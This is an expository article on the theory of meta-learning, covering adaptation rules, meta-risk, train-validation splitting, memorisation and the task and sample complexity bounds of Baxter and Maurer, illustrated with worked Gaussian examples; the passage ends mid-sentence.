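# Meta-learning as learning an adaptation rule: meta-risk, new and shifted tasks, and bounds on how many tasks and samples are needed

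## What an adaptation rule is, and what is learned across tasks

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is the branch of machine learning in which a system uses its experience of many problems to get better at new ones. Unlike an ordinary learning program, which starts every problem from the same place, a meta-learning program first works through a collection of related problems and learns from them a procedure for turning a few examples of the next problem into a working predictor. Typical applications are recognising a new kind of object from one or two pictures, or finding the way out of an unfamiliar maze after a few attempts.

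### Learning one task

In learning theory a *task* is a probability distribution over data points. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011; first appeared in 2000) uses the task of recognising Mary's face. Each data point is an image with a label, 1 if the face is Mary's and 0 otherwise, and the distribution, written τ, determines how often each labelled image occurs. The learner does not know τ and must choose a parameter W using a *sample* Z of m independent draws from τ. For a neural network, W is the list of numbers that determines what the network computes. A *loss* function ℓ(W, z) scores W on a single data point z. Here the loss is 0 if the predicted label is correct and 1 if it is wrong.

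The *risk* of W is its expected loss on a fresh data point from τ, which in this example is the true error rate. The *empirical risk* is the average loss over the sample, (1/m) Σⱼ ℓ(W, zⱼ). The *generalisation error* is the gap between the two. The learner can compute only the empirical risk, and if it picked W because its empirical risk was low, the risk is usually higher. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares this to choosing an archer for a competition by asking each candidate for one shot. A poor archer may get lucky, and the more poor archers there are, the more likely it is that one of them wins the trial.

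Theorems control this gap with *high-probability bounds*. Suppose the learner chooses among K candidate values of W and the loss lies between 0 and 1. A standard result, which Maurer (2005), in *Algorithmic Stability and Meta-Learning*, uses as his starting point, is that with probability at least 1−δ

risk ≤ empirical risk + √((ln K + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

The probability is over the draw of the sample. If many people each drew their own m data points from the same τ, the inequality would hold for at least a share 1−δ of them, though none could tell from their own data whether it held for them. The guarantee must hold for every τ, a requirement that *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) includes in its definition of a generalisation bound. Such guarantees are usually called "probably approximately correct", where δ measures the "probably" and the size of the gap measures the "approximately".

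With a thousand candidates and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.02 for 10,000 data points and 0.22 for a hundred. For five data points it is 0.995, so the bound allows an error rate up to 99.5 percentage points above the measured one, which rules out almost nothing. Theorists call a bound that rules out nothing *vacuous*. Fewer candidates would shrink the square root, but as Baxter points out, a learner with no good solution among its candidates cannot learn however much data it gets. So a learner with a tiny sample needs a small set of candidates that includes a good one. That advance restriction is its *inductive bias*. Human experts have traditionally supplied it by hand, and meta-learning tries to get it from other tasks.

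Many of the bounds also use a measure of how far apart two probability distributions P and Q are. The *KL divergence* D(P‖Q) is the average, over draws from P, of the logarithm of the ratio of the draw's probability under P to its probability under Q. It is zero when P and Q are identical, generally differs from D(Q‖P), and is infinite if P gives positive probability to an event that has probability zero under Q. The *total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event. It is never more than 1 or more than √(D(P‖Q)/2), so it must be small when the KL divergence is small.

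### From one task to many

Baxter's central assumption is that tasks come from a probability distribution, the *environment*, written 𝒯. In his handwriting example, telling A from every other character is one task, telling B from every other character is another, and a preprocessing step that straightens and centres the image helps with all such tasks. The learner receives n tasks from the environment, with m data points from each, and uses all the data to set a shared *meta-parameter* θ. Later a new task arrives from 𝒯 with its own m data points, and the learner combines these with θ to produce a W for that task. A good θ makes the expected loss of W on fresh data small.

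Maurer lines the two levels up, so that a whole sample takes the place that a single data point has in ordinary learning.

| | Learning one task | Learning across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One draw gives | a data point | a sample of m data points |
| Draws come from | the task τ | the environment 𝒯 |
| Number of draws | m | n |
| The learner selects | a parameter W | a meta-parameter θ |

So a million photographs of Mary still count as one draw from the environment. *Learning to Infer* (2026), an analysis of networks trained to carry out statistical inference, therefore uses the number of independent tasks as its sample size and treats the number of observations per task as a separate quantity.

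θ determines a procedure called the *adaptation rule*, or base learner. Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as a conditional distribution of W given Z and θ, which allows the rule to be random, as when training visits the data in random order.

### Five forms of the rule

All adaptation rules take a sample and θ as input and give W as output. Designs differ in what θ is.

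In the best-known method, MAML, θ is a starting point for gradient descent, which lowers a loss by repeatedly moving the parameters a little in the direction that reduces it. W is the result of taking one or a few such steps from θ (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017, *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*). To find θ, MAML draws a training task, takes the steps using a few of its data points, measures the loss of the resulting W on other data points from the same task, and changes θ to reduce that loss. The network needs no extra parameters, since θ and W are different values of the same ones.

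θ can also be a centre towards which the solution is pulled. For tasks with linear predictors, this rule picks the W that minimises

(1/m) Σⱼ ℓ(W, zⱼ) + (λ/2) ‖W − θ‖²,

so that W fits the sample but pays for its distance from θ, at a rate λ. Denevi, Ciliberto and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-to-Learn Stochastic Gradient Descent with Biased Regularization*, worked out when this helps, for a version that processes the data points one at a time. Their bound on the excess error is proportional, up to a logarithm, to V/√m, where V is a typical distance between θ and the best parameters of the individual tasks. Suppose those best parameters all lie at distance 1 from their common mean, and the mean lies at distance 10 from zero. Pulling towards the mean then gives a bound about ten times smaller than pulling towards zero, and because of the square root, a learner with the wrong centre would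 need roughly a hundred times as many samples per task to make up for it. If the common mean happens to be zero, learning it gains nothing. The best λ in their analysis grows as the tasks cluster more tightly and falls as m grows: a learner with plenty of data should let go of the centre.

A third design, one of Maurer's own examples, splits the predictor in two. θ is a *feature map*, which converts a raw input into a shorter list of useful numbers, and W is a small "head" applied to those features, often with just one weight per feature. Twenty examples can determine ten weights much better than the thousands that raw pixels would require. Some versions have almost no head. Baxter describes a 1998 experiment in which he and Peter Bartlett learned a measure of distance between images from 400 Japanese characters, then used it unchanged to learn 2,600 characters not used in training. Learning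 a new character only required storing examples to compare against.

Hierarchical Bayesian statistics, the earliest approach in Baxter's survey, treats θ as a *prior*, a probability distribution over W that the learner holds before seeing data from the task. The sample turns the prior into a posterior distribution, and the learner takes W from the posterior. In PAC-Bayes theory, the gap between true and empirical risk is small when the posterior stays close to the prior in KL divergence. *Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning via PAC-Bayes and Uniform Stability* (2021) applies a bound of this kind to distributions over θ itself, and *Provable Data Scaling Law for Meta Learning via Complexity Minimization* (2026) summarises the general construction as a hierarchy of meta-priors and task-specific posteriors. The prior is closely related to the centre, because the KL divergence between two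 Gaussian distributions of the same fixed width is proportional to the squared distance between their means, which is the penalty in the formula above.

In the fifth form, θ is the complete set of weights of a transformer. The prompt contains m labelled examples of a task, followed by an unlabelled query, and the network outputs a prediction for the query. The weights stay fixed, so no separate W is fitted. The function from queries to answers that the network computes with those examples in the prompt takes the place of W. *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026) sets this up formally. A task is a function f drawn at random from a distribution over functions, the examples are pairs (x, f(x)), and training minimises the average error over many such prompts. *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification* (2025) suggests thinking of each task as an individual user,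 whose few examples the model must generalise from without further training. These networks have no visible division into outer and inner stages of learning, but according to the survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they fit the same two-level scheme, with one variable that holds the knowledge common to all tasks.

Finn and colleagues use "fast adaptation", a common phrase in this literature, to mean that a new task should take only a few data points and a few training iterations. The first requirement concerns statistics and the second computing time, and a method can meet one without the other. A transformer performs no parameter updates on a new task, yet it may still need many examples in its prompt to predict well. Baxter separates the two requirements, and his theorems concern only the number of examples. In classification, a "K-shot" task supplies K examples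 of each class, so a five-shot task with five classes has m = 25.

### Multi-task learning and fine-tuning

Multi-task learning also trains on several tasks at once and often shares features between them, but its aim is to do well on that fixed list of tasks. *Advances and Challenges in Meta-Learning* (2023) notes that multi-task learning makes no distinction between training tasks and test tasks. In meta-learning, the training tasks are a sample, and the aim is to do well on new tasks. *Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) adds that multi-task learning optimises at a single level, while meta-learning has an objective above the learning of each task. Baxter regards adjusting the bias for a fixed set of problems as ordinary learning with a richer set of candidates. For example, a system trained to tell twenty colleagues apart has no guarantee of recognising a twenty-first,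 but a theorem can provide one if the twenty faces are a sample from an environment of faces.

Ordinary fine-tuning looks more like meta-learning, since the model adapts to a new task. *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) points out that it can still lack the meta-objective. Pre-training picks the parameters that do best on the pre-training data before any adaptation, whereas MAML picks the parameters that do best after adaptation.

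The two criteria can disagree even when there is only one number to learn. Let task A have the loss ½W² and task B the loss (W−1)², and let adaptation be one gradient step of size ½. Pre-training on both tasks together settles at W = 2/3, which minimizes the sum of the two losses. But one step on task B reaches its solution, W = 1, from any starting point, while one step on task A only halves the distance to its solution, W = 0. The best starting point is therefore θ = 0, from which both tasks end with zero loss. Starting at 2/3 leaves task A with a loss of 1/18.

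Large language models became able to learn from examples in a prompt as a by-product of large-scale training, so a system can acquire an adaptation rule that its training objective doesn't explicitly include.

### Why the tasks need an environment

Maurer motivates the environment with the *no-free-lunch theorem*, which concerns averages over all conceivable tasks. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) quotes a version from the 1990s, in which every learner has the same 50% average accuracy on unseen examples over all problems with two labels. For example, three unseen inputs have eight possible labellings, and if all eight are equally likely whatever the training data were, any set of predictions gets half the labels right on average. If all tasks were equally likely, no θ would be better than any other, and experience of a thousand tasks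 would not help with the next. Maurer points out that real tasks are far from equally likely, so a learner that gathers information about their distribution can hope to find an algorithm that beats the others, though "only on average" over that distribution.

There is good evidence that real tasks are far from uniform. Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real tables and image collections. Random labels would hardly compress at all, but these compressed so much that the hypothesis of uniformly random labels became untenable. They also found similar simplicity in very different domains, and a matching preference for simple patterns in standard networks. These findings support Maurer's premise, but they also mean that a good general-purpose learner already has part of the advantage one might credit to a learned θ. Meta-learning can still add the structure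 particular to an environment, such as what handwritten characters have in common.

Learning across tasks still requires assumptions. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) argues that the valid lesson of these theorems is that every learner that works from data alone must have some inductive bias. A meta-learner has one too, because its designer chooses a form for the rule, such as gradient descent from a shared starting point or a linear head on shared features, and assumes that the training tasks are independent draws from the same 𝒯 as future tasks.

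The guarantee is an average, so the rule may still do badly on some tasks. Baxter uses Markov's inequality to limit how many: if the average error across the environment is 5%, at most one task in ten can have an error of 50% or more. This limit holds for tasks from 𝒯, but a rule that is excellent for handwritten characters can be poor for fingerprints, and Liu starts from the observation that in practice the test tasks typically come from a different environment, 𝒰.

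## Population and empirical meta-risk

The population meta-risk of θ is the average loss on future tasks after adapting to each of them. A learner needs this quantity to choose θ, but it can measure losses only on the n training tasks. The average of those losses is the empirical meta-risk, and most of the theory of meta-learning concerns the difference between the two.

### Two averages

Liu writes the *population meta-risk* of θ as a chain of expected values, one for each thing that chance decides:

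L_𝒯(θ) = E_τ E_Z E_W E_z ℓ(W, z).

The innermost average in the formula is over fresh data points z from τ, with the task τ and the parameter W held fixed, and it gives the ordinary risk of W. The next average is over W, because the adaptation rule may be random. The third is over the sample Z, since a different sample of m data points from the same task would give a different W. The outermost is over tasks τ from the environment 𝒯. In the face example, the formula gives the error rate on new photographs after adapting to m labelled photographs for one person, averaged over randomly chosen people and photographs.

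The *empirical meta-risk* uses only the training data:

L̂(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ E_W [(1/m) Σⱼ ℓ(Wᵢ, zᵢⱼ)].

Here zᵢⱼ is the j-th data point of training task i, and Wᵢ is the parameter that the rule returns for that task. L̂(θ) replaces the average over the environment with an average over n tasks, and the average over each whole task with an average over m data points. It tends to be too low because the rule computed Wᵢ from the same m points used to measure its loss, and because the learner picked θ for doing well on the same n tasks.

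The *meta-generalisation error* is L_𝒯(θ) − L̂(θ), averaged over the training data. This error is in-distribution because the new tasks come from 𝒯, as the training tasks do. The out-of-distribution version replaces 𝒯 with 𝒰 in the first term. Liu subtracts in the opposite order, so his error is negative when a learner does worse on new tasks than in training. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning and Applications* (Jose and Simeone, 2021) uses the order given here, but its bounds are on the absolute value of the difference, so they hold for either order.

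### The benchmark for θ

Maurer calls the population meta-risk of a deterministic rule the *transfer risk*. It is the expected loss of the algorithm's output after training on m data points from a random task.

In Baxter's model, θ instead selects a set of candidate values of W, and its risk is the lowest risk that any candidate achieves on each task, averaged over tasks. This risk does not depend on the sample size m, because it measures whether the set contains a good solution, not whether the learner would find it. Enlarging the set never increases this risk, but it makes choosing a candidate harder for a learner with few examples. Baxter addresses this difficulty in a separate theorem about the number of examples a new task requires. Maurer's quantity is more relevant for a learner with few examples, since it includes the loss from picking a poor candidate.

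Baxter's empirical version of the meta-risk uses the lowest average loss that any candidate achieves on each training sample. He notes that this estimate is biased, because the candidate that fits a sample best may do so by luck.

The *excess meta-risk* is L_𝒯(θ) minus the lowest value of L_𝒯 that any θ reaches with the same rule, so it measures only the loss from learning θ imperfectly. Riou, Alquier and Chérief-Abdellatif (2023), in *Bayes meets Bernstein at the Meta Level*, compare against a stricter benchmark, the *oracle meta-risk*, which is the average over tasks of the lowest risk that any W achieves on each task. Reaching it would require knowing the best predictor for every task in advance. Even the best θ usually has a higher meta-risk than the oracle, because m samples don't fully determine a task's best predictor.

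### A worked example

Suppose that every task is to predict a number. Task τ has a mean μ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean θ₀ and variance 1. Each data point is μ plus independent normal noise of variance 4. The learner gets m = 4 data points from a task, predicts a number W, and incurs the loss (W − z)² on a new data point z from the same task. Each task could be a person, whose typical blood pressure the learner estimates from four noisy readings.

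The adaptation rule W = (θ + x̄)/2 sets W to the midpoint between the shared centre θ and the mean x̄ of the task's four data points. The learner sets θ to the average of all the training data, which minimizes the empirical meta-risk L̂ because θ affects L̂ only through the average of (θ − x̄ᵢ)²/4 over the training tasks.

The population meta-risk comes first. A fresh data point differs from μ by noise of variance 4, which no W can avoid, so the risk of W is 4 + (W − μ)². On a new task,

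W − μ = ½(θ − θ₀) + ½(θ₀ − μ) + ½(x̄ − μ).

The last two terms are independent, with mean zero. The variance of θ₀ − μ is 1, and that of x̄ − μ is 4/4 = 1. Squaring and averaging gives

L_𝒯(θ) = 4 + ¼[(θ − θ₀)² + 1 + 1] = 4.5 + (θ − θ₀)²/4.

The learned θ is an average of n sample means. Each sample mean has variance 2 around θ₀, 1 from the spread of tasks and 1 from noise, so (θ − θ₀)² is 2/n on average. The population meta-risk is therefore 4.5 + 0.5/n on average.

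Training task i's contribution to the empirical meta-risk is the average squared distance from Wᵢ to the task's four data points. This equals the average squared distance from x̄ᵢ to those points, plus (Wᵢ − x̄ᵢ)². The first term averages 3, less than the noise variance of 4, because x̄ᵢ is the mean of those same points. The second term is (θ − x̄ᵢ)²/4. The n sample means have variance 2, but their squared distance from θ averages only 2(1 − 1/n) because θ is their mean. The empirical meta-risk therefore averages 3 + ¼ · 2(1 − 1/n) = 3.5 − 0.5/n.

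The case n = 1 gives a quick check. With one training task, θ equals x̄₁, so W₁ is the sample mean and the empirical meta-risk is 3, which agrees with 3.5 − 0.5. On a new task, θ is a noisy sample mean from a different task, so the risk is 4 + ¼(2 + 1 + 1) = 5, which agrees with 4.5 + 0.5.

Other ways of choosing W complete the picture:

| Choice of W | Average loss on the task's own sample | Average loss on fresh data |
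|---|---|---|
| Sample mean x̄ alone | 3 | 5 |
| (θ + x̄)/2, θ learned from n tasks | 3.5 − 0.5/n | 4.5 + 0.5/n |
| (θ₀ + x̄)/2, best centre known | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| μ itself, known to the oracle | 4 | 4 |

The two columns rank the choices in exactly opposite order. Someone who compared them by loss on the training samples would pick the sample mean and throw away everything learned from other tasks. (With n = 1 nothing is lost by that, since the learned centre gives 5 as well.)

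### What the gap consists of

The meta-generalisation error in the example is 1 + 1/n. Jose and Simeone separate its sources by inserting an intermediate quantity, the average loss of a new task's W on that task's own sample; Maurer's proof uses a similar step. In the example this quantity is 3.5 + 0.5/n. It differs from the population meta-risk by 1, which is the sample-level error, and from the empirical meta-risk by 1/n, which is the task-level error.

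More training tasks shrink only the task-level error. With a million tasks, the learner would know θ₀ almost perfectly, but the loss on its training samples would still understate the loss on fresh data by 1, because noise in the sample moves x̄, and therefore W, towards the same points used to compute the training loss. For a rule that gives x̄ the weight a, this gap equals 2a times the noise variance divided by m, or 2 · ½ · 4/4 = 1. Jose and Simeone obtain the same expression for tasks that consist of predicting a biased coin. With 16 samples per task, and the weight raised to its new optimum of 0.8, the gap would fall to 0.4.

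With ten training tasks, the excess meta-risk is 0.05, much smaller than the meta-generalisation error of 1.1. The learner does 0.55 worse than the oracle's benchmark of 4, and 0.5 of that remains however many tasks it sees. A large gap between training and test therefore does not imply a badly learned θ. The gap can also be small when θ is poor. For example, a learner that always outputs θ₀ + 10, whatever the data, has an average loss of 105 on both the training samples and fresh data.

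The excess falls as 1/n, whereas many bounds fall only as 1/√n. The loss is flat at its minimum, so when θ differs from θ₀ by order 1/√n, the loss rises by the order of that difference squared, which is 1/n. Riou and colleagues prove a result of this kind for learned priors. Their adaptation rule, the Gibbs algorithm, draws W at random from a distribution that reweights the prior, giving exponentially less weight to values that do badly on the sample. For bounded losses, having to learn the prior from n tasks adds a risk of order 1/n, even when the individual tasks are too noisy for learning at a similarly fast rate within each of them.

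### Adapting on one half and scoring on the other

The learner can split each training task's sample in two, as MAML does, computing W from one part and measuring the loss on the other. Since W does not depend on the second part, the average loss on it is an unbiased estimate of the risk of W. Jose and Simeone show that the sample-level part of the gap then vanishes on average, leaving only the task-level part.

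The price is that the split score estimates the risk of adapting on fewer samples. In the example, a learner could adapt on two data points and score on the other two. The mean of two points has noise variance 2, so the sample deserves less trust, and the best weights become 1/3 for the sample mean and 2/3 for the centre. With θ = θ₀ the risk is

4 + (2/3)² · 1 + (1/3)² · 2 ≈ 4.67.

If the learner has all four data points when it meets a new task, it can reach a risk of 4.5, so the split score is about 0.17 too high and the unsplit score is 1 too low. Maurer's definitions include a less pessimistic version of the split, the *leave-one-out estimator*, which adapts on m − 1 points, scores on the remaining one, and averages over all m choices of that point. Here it would estimate the risk of adapting on three samples, about 4.57 with the best weight, and would require four adaptations per task.

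Splitting also wastes data when the learner uses the score to choose θ. Without splitting, each task contributes its sample mean, which has variance 2, to the estimate of θ₀. If the learner minimises the 2 + 2 split score instead, each task contributes a combination of its two half-means with variance 6, so the learner needs three times as many tasks to estimate θ₀ equally well. The task-level part of the gap also grows, from 1/n to about 5.3/n, so the split score has the larger total gap when there are four or fewer training tasks.

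### When splitting helps

Bai, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *How Important is the Train-Validation Split in Meta-Learning?*, studied this trade-off for linear predictors that the rule pulls towards a learned centre θ. They found that splitting is the safe choice without assumptions about how the data arise, because the expected split score equals the population meta-risk of the same rule adapting on the smaller sample. With enough tasks, the minimiser of the split score is therefore the right θ for that rule. The unsplit score has no such guarantee. They constructed tasks with a single input variable and a lopsided distribution on which the unsplit score is minimised at the wrong θ for every sample size and every strength of pull, and the excess meta-risk stays above zero even with unlimited tasks.

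The unsplit version needs fewer tasks when a linear predictor fits every task exactly, without noise. Both scores then have their minimum at the mean of the tasks' true parameters, but the unsplit version estimates this mean more efficiently. Bai and colleagues calculated the difference for large d and m, where d is the number of parameters. The squared error of the learned centre is proportional to C/n. With the best settings and γ = d/m, C is 1 + γ for the split version and at most the larger of 1 + 5γ/27 and 5/27 + γ for the unsplit version. At γ = 1 these values are 2 and about 1.19, so the split version needs about 1.7 times as many tasks. The best split in this setting uses all the data for scoring and none for adaptation.

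Saunshi, Gupta and Hu (2021) reached the opposite conclusion for a learned feature map in *A Representation Learning Perspective on the Importance of Train-Validation Splitting in Meta-Learning*. In their model, inputs have d coordinates, but only k directions in the input space matter for any task, with k much smaller than d. The adaptation rule fits a linear head W to the features, and a good θ keeps the k useful directions and drops the rest. The labels are noisy.

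The unsplit score then favours the wrong feature map. A map that keeps r directions lets the head fit noise in r directions, which leaves at least a share (m − r)/m of the noise unfitted. Take d = 50, k = 5 and m = 20. The correct map leaves at least three quarters of the noise in the training loss, while a map that keeps all 50 directions can leave none, so the useless map scores better. Saunshi and colleagues prove that there is always a feature map whose unsplit score is arbitrarily close to the minimum but which still needs on the order of d samples on a new task. A good map may also have a low unsplit score, but minimising that score does not favour it. With splitting, fitting the noise in one half does not reduce the loss on the other. Given enough tasks, a little label noise, and an adaptation half whose size is at least some multiple of k, every near-minimiser of the split score keeps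 exactly the k useful directions, so a new task needs on the order of k samples.

In their simulation with d = 50, k = 5 and 15 samples from each new task, the features learned with splitting gave a loss of 0.40, compared with 0.38 for the ideal features. The features learned without splitting gave 0.69 at best, and the raw inputs gave 0.99.

Experiments with neural networks from the same period also conflict on whether splitting helps. In 2020 Bai and colleagues trained networks to classify photographs into 20 classes from five examples of each, and got 34% accuracy without splitting and 21% with it. A year later Saunshi and colleagues trained networks to classify handwritten characters into 20 classes from one example of each, and one method reached 91% with splitting and 18% without. Saunshi and colleagues attribute the conflict to an extra penalty in the unsplit method that Bai and colleagues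 used, although the formula Bai and colleagues print for that method has no such term. When Saunshi and colleagues added a penalty on the size of the features to their own unsplit method, it recovered most of the lost accuracy.

The Gaussian example suggests a more general reason for the disagreement. The unsplit score is too low by the same amount, 1, for every fixed value of θ. This error doesn't move the minimum, so the learner can safely skip the split and use all the data. If the learner also has to learn the weight a that the rule gives to the sample mean, the unsplit score becomes 3 + 2(1 − a)²(1 − 1/n), which is lowest at a = 1. The learner would then use the sample mean alone and have a loss of 5 on new tasks. With enough tasks, the 2 + 2 split would lead it to a = 1/3, which is not quite the best weight for four samples but gives a loss of 4.56, close to the best possible 4.5. So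 the split matters when θ controls how closely the rule follows the sample, as a feature map does. When θ is only a centre, splitting may just waste data, though the lopsided tasks of Bai and colleagues show that skipping the split is not always safe even then.

Training a transformer to adapt in context already includes the split, because the loss is computed on a query that is not among the labelled examples in the prompt.

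### Low loss without adaptation

Splitting protects against fitting the noise in a task's sample, but not against the network ignoring the sample altogether. Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, call this the memorisation problem. They define complete memorisation as the case where the prediction is statistically independent of the task's sample, given θ and the query.

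In one of their examples, a network has to report the angle by which a pictured object has turned from its standard position. Each object is a task, and the standard position can be worked out from the labelled pictures in its sample. With only 50 training objects, a network can learn to recognise each one and store its standard position in the weights. It then answers correctly for new pictures of those objects without using the sample. Its empirical meta-risk is low with or without splitting, because the held-out pictures show the same 50 objects. For an object it has never seen, the weights contain no standard position, and training gave the network no practice in working one out from the sample.

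The Gaussian example shows why training can lead to this solution. Suppose that every data point includes the name of its task, and that training supplies an unlimited number of points from each of the n tasks. A table that lists the mean of each training task then achieves a loss of 4 on fresh data from those tasks, while the best adaptation rule with four samples achieves 4.5. The table has no entry for a new task, and if the learner falls back on the average of the listed means, its loss is 5 + 1/n. In the pose problem, Yin and colleagues also found that training runs ending in memorisation had lower training error than runs ending in adaptation.

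Designers of few-shot image benchmarks usually avoid the problem by shuffling labels. For each five-class task, they randomly assign the numbers 1 to 5 to the classes. The picture alone then no longer determines the right number, so the network must use the sample. When Yin and colleagues instead gave each class a permanent number, MAML's accuracy on handwritten characters with 20 classes and one example of each was 7.8%, little better than the 5% expected from guessing. High accuracy on the training tasks *before* adaptation is a useful symptom of the problem. It was high in these runs, whereas a network that depended on the sample would have been near chance.

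Shuffling isn't always possible. Another of their examples is a system that learns to suggest prescriptions, with each patient as a task and the patient's medical history as the sample. Nobody can assign drugs to symptoms at random to force the system to use the history. For such cases, Yin and colleagues make the weights that adaptation leaves unchanged random, and add a penalty to the training loss based on the KL divergence between the distribution of those weights and a fixed normal distribution. Storing the answers to many tasks requires precise weights and so incurs a large penalty, while a rule that gets the answer from the sample needs less precision. If the penalty is too strong, however, the network cannot store what it needs to adapt.

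With this penalty, accuracy on the characters with permanent numbers rose from 7.8% to 83.3%. The squared error in the pose problem fell from 5.39 to 2.26. Ordinary weight decay, which shrinks all the weights alike, did not solve the problem for the second method tested. On photographs, with five classes and one example of each, accuracy rose less, from 26.3% to 43.6%, which is only slightly above the 41.1% achieved by choosing the class of the most similar example.

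These experiments are several years old, but the definition of memorisation does not depend on the architecture, so a transformer that adapts in context can fail in the same way whenever the query alone reveals its training task. Extra data reduces memorisation only if it adds new tasks. Pictures of new objects would make memorising harder, but more pictures of the same 50 objects would make their standard positions easier to memorise.

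## Why both the number of tasks and the samples per task matter

In the Gaussian example, the meta-generalisation error had a task-level part of 1/n and a sample-level part of 1. Maurer proved an inequality that separates these two parts for any adaptation rule and any environment. It shows why extra samples cannot make up for too few tasks, or vice versa.

### Separating the two errors

Let e(θ, Z) be a score that the learner can compute from θ and the sample Z of one task. It could be the average loss of W on the points of Z, or the leave-one-out estimate. Adding and subtracting the expected score gives

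L_𝒯(θ) = E_Z e(θ, Z) + E_τ E_Z [r(W, τ) − e(θ, Z)],

where r(W, τ) is the risk of W on the task τ, and Z is a sample from a new task. The bracket is the amount by which the score misjudges W on that task. The learner does not know the environment, and θ depends on the training data, so Maurer replaces the average of the bracket with a worst case over all tasks τ and all values θ′ that the learner might return:

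L_𝒯(θ) ≤ E_Z e(θ, Z) + sup |E_Z [r(W, τ) − e(θ′, Z)]|.

The learner can estimate the expected score E_Z e(θ, Z) from its n training samples, each of which gives one value of e. By Maurer's parallel between the two levels, any theorem about one task applies to this estimate, with n in place of m. The supremum concerns a single task and does not depend on n, so only a larger m or a better score can reduce it.

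An extreme case shows that more samples per task (m) cannot replace more tasks (n). Suppose that every label is 0 in half of all tasks and 1 in the other half, and that the rule always predicts 0, whatever its sample. Its error rate is 0% on half the tasks and 100% on the other half, so its meta-risk is 0.5. With 25 training tasks, the empirical meta-risk is the share of those tasks whose labels are 1, which has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Adding a million data points to each of the 25 tasks would not change that share.

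Maurer's example of the opposite failure is a rule that stores the sample and gives each new image the label of the most similar stored image. Every stored image is most similar to itself, so the average loss on the sample is zero in practically every task. Observing a million tasks would show that the expected value of this loss is zero, but the error rate on new images could still be anything.

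### Baxter's theorem

Baxter had already proved that enough tasks, with enough samples of each, control both errors. His θ selects a set of candidates, and only the best of them counts. Suppose the learner will accept an error of ε, and that

n ≥ max{ (256/ε²) ln(8C₁/δ), 64/ε² } and

m ≥ max{ (256/(nε²)) ln(8C₂/δ), 64/ε² }.

Then, with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of tasks and samples, the population meta-risk of every θ exceeds its empirical meta-risk by at most ε. Because this bound holds for all θ at once, it applies however the learner chooses θ.

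C₁ and C₂ are *capacities*. The capacity of a family is the fewest representatives needed to put every member within a tolerance, here ε/32, of at least one of them, under whichever distribution makes that number largest. C₁ measures how differently the values of θ can treat tasks. Each θ assigns to every task the lowest risk its candidates reach, and two values of θ can share a representative if these risks are close on average over tasks. C₂ measures how differently the learner can fit data. Each choice of one θ and n candidates from its set, one per training task, defines a function that assigns an average loss to any n data points, one from each task. C₂ is the capacity of the family of these functions.

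The role of C₂ is easiest to see with finite sets. Suppose there are K values of θ, and each selects a set of J candidates. The learner picks one set and then one candidate for each of the n tasks, so C₂ is at most K·Jⁿ, and its logarithm is at most ln K + n ln J. Apart from the floor of 64/ε², the condition on m then becomes

m ≥ (256/ε²) [ln J + (ln K + ln(8/δ))/n].

The bound on m, the number of samples per task, includes the full ln J for choosing a candidate within the set, but the n tasks share the ln K for choosing the set, so each needs only (ln K)/n. With a single task, these terms add up to ln K + ln J. Baxter proves that for any family, the bound on m never rises as tasks are added, and at best falls as 1/n.

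### Choosing among a thousand candidates

With K = 1000, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, C₁ is at most 1000, since each θ can be its own representative. Baxter's condition then requires 25,600 × ln(160,000), or about 307,000 tasks, with at least 6,400 samples from each, for a total of nearly two billion data points. If each θ has just two candidates, the required m rises from 6,400 to about 17,700.

Maurer has a much smaller number for the task-level part. If the learner chooses among K rules, then with probability at least 1−δ the expected score of the chosen rule exceeds its average score on the training tasks by at most

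√((ln K + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

This is the bound for choosing among K parameters on a single task, with n in place of m. It falls to 0.1 at 496 tasks.

| Result | Tasks needed | What it bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Baxter's theorem | about 307,000 | lowest risk in the chosen set, with both errors |
| Maurer's theorem for infinite families | about 144,500 | risk of the W that the rule returns, with both errors |
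| Maurer's bound for a finite list of rules | 496 | expected score, with the task-level error only |

Most of the difference comes from the proofs. The theorems in the first two rows also cover infinite families, such as all settings of a neural network's weights. Their proofs replace the family with a finite grid, and each step loosens the bound by a constant factor. A list of a thousand rules needs no grid. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that one rule's average score over n tasks is off by more than ε, and adding up the thousand probabilities completes the proof. This lowers the constant in front of the logarithm from 256 to ½, which accounts for a factor of 512 out of about 620.

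The table also compares different quantities. Baxter's theorem bounds the lowest risk in the set, which a learner with few samples may not reach. The figure of 496 tasks leaves out the sample-level error when the score is the loss on the sample itself.

With the leave-one-out score, many tasks can make up for few samples per task, provided the learner will adapt to m−1 samples, where m is the number sampled from each task. Maurer's bound for this case has no condition on m. With 496 tasks and six samples of each, fewer than 3,000 data points in all, a learner can choose among a thousand rules for adapting to five samples, and with 95% confidence the meta-risk of the chosen rule exceeds its measured score by at most 0.1. That score may still be bad, since five samples may be too few for any of the thousand rules to work well. Baxter's theorem needs thousands of samples per task because it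 compares the best fit to each sample with the best possible risk, and the best fit to a small sample looks much better than it is.

All these counts are worst cases, sufficient for every environment, including those where a rule succeeds completely on some tasks and fails completely on others. They also allow for a thousand rules that all err independently. In that situation 496 is reasonable, because if each rule's loss on each task were an independent fair coin flip between 0 and 1, the learner would need about 380 tasks to keep all thousand averages from falling more than 0.1 below their expected value with 95% probability. Real rules are usually alike, so they tend to err on the same tasks, and their losses vary less. If every score were known to stay within a range of width 0.1, the same inequality would require only five tasks.

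### Learned features

Baxter's main application is a neural network that computes features, with a small head for each task. Let b be the number of weights in the feature network, and let a be the number of features, which is about the number of weights in a head. With ε and δ fixed, and up to constants, the theorem requires

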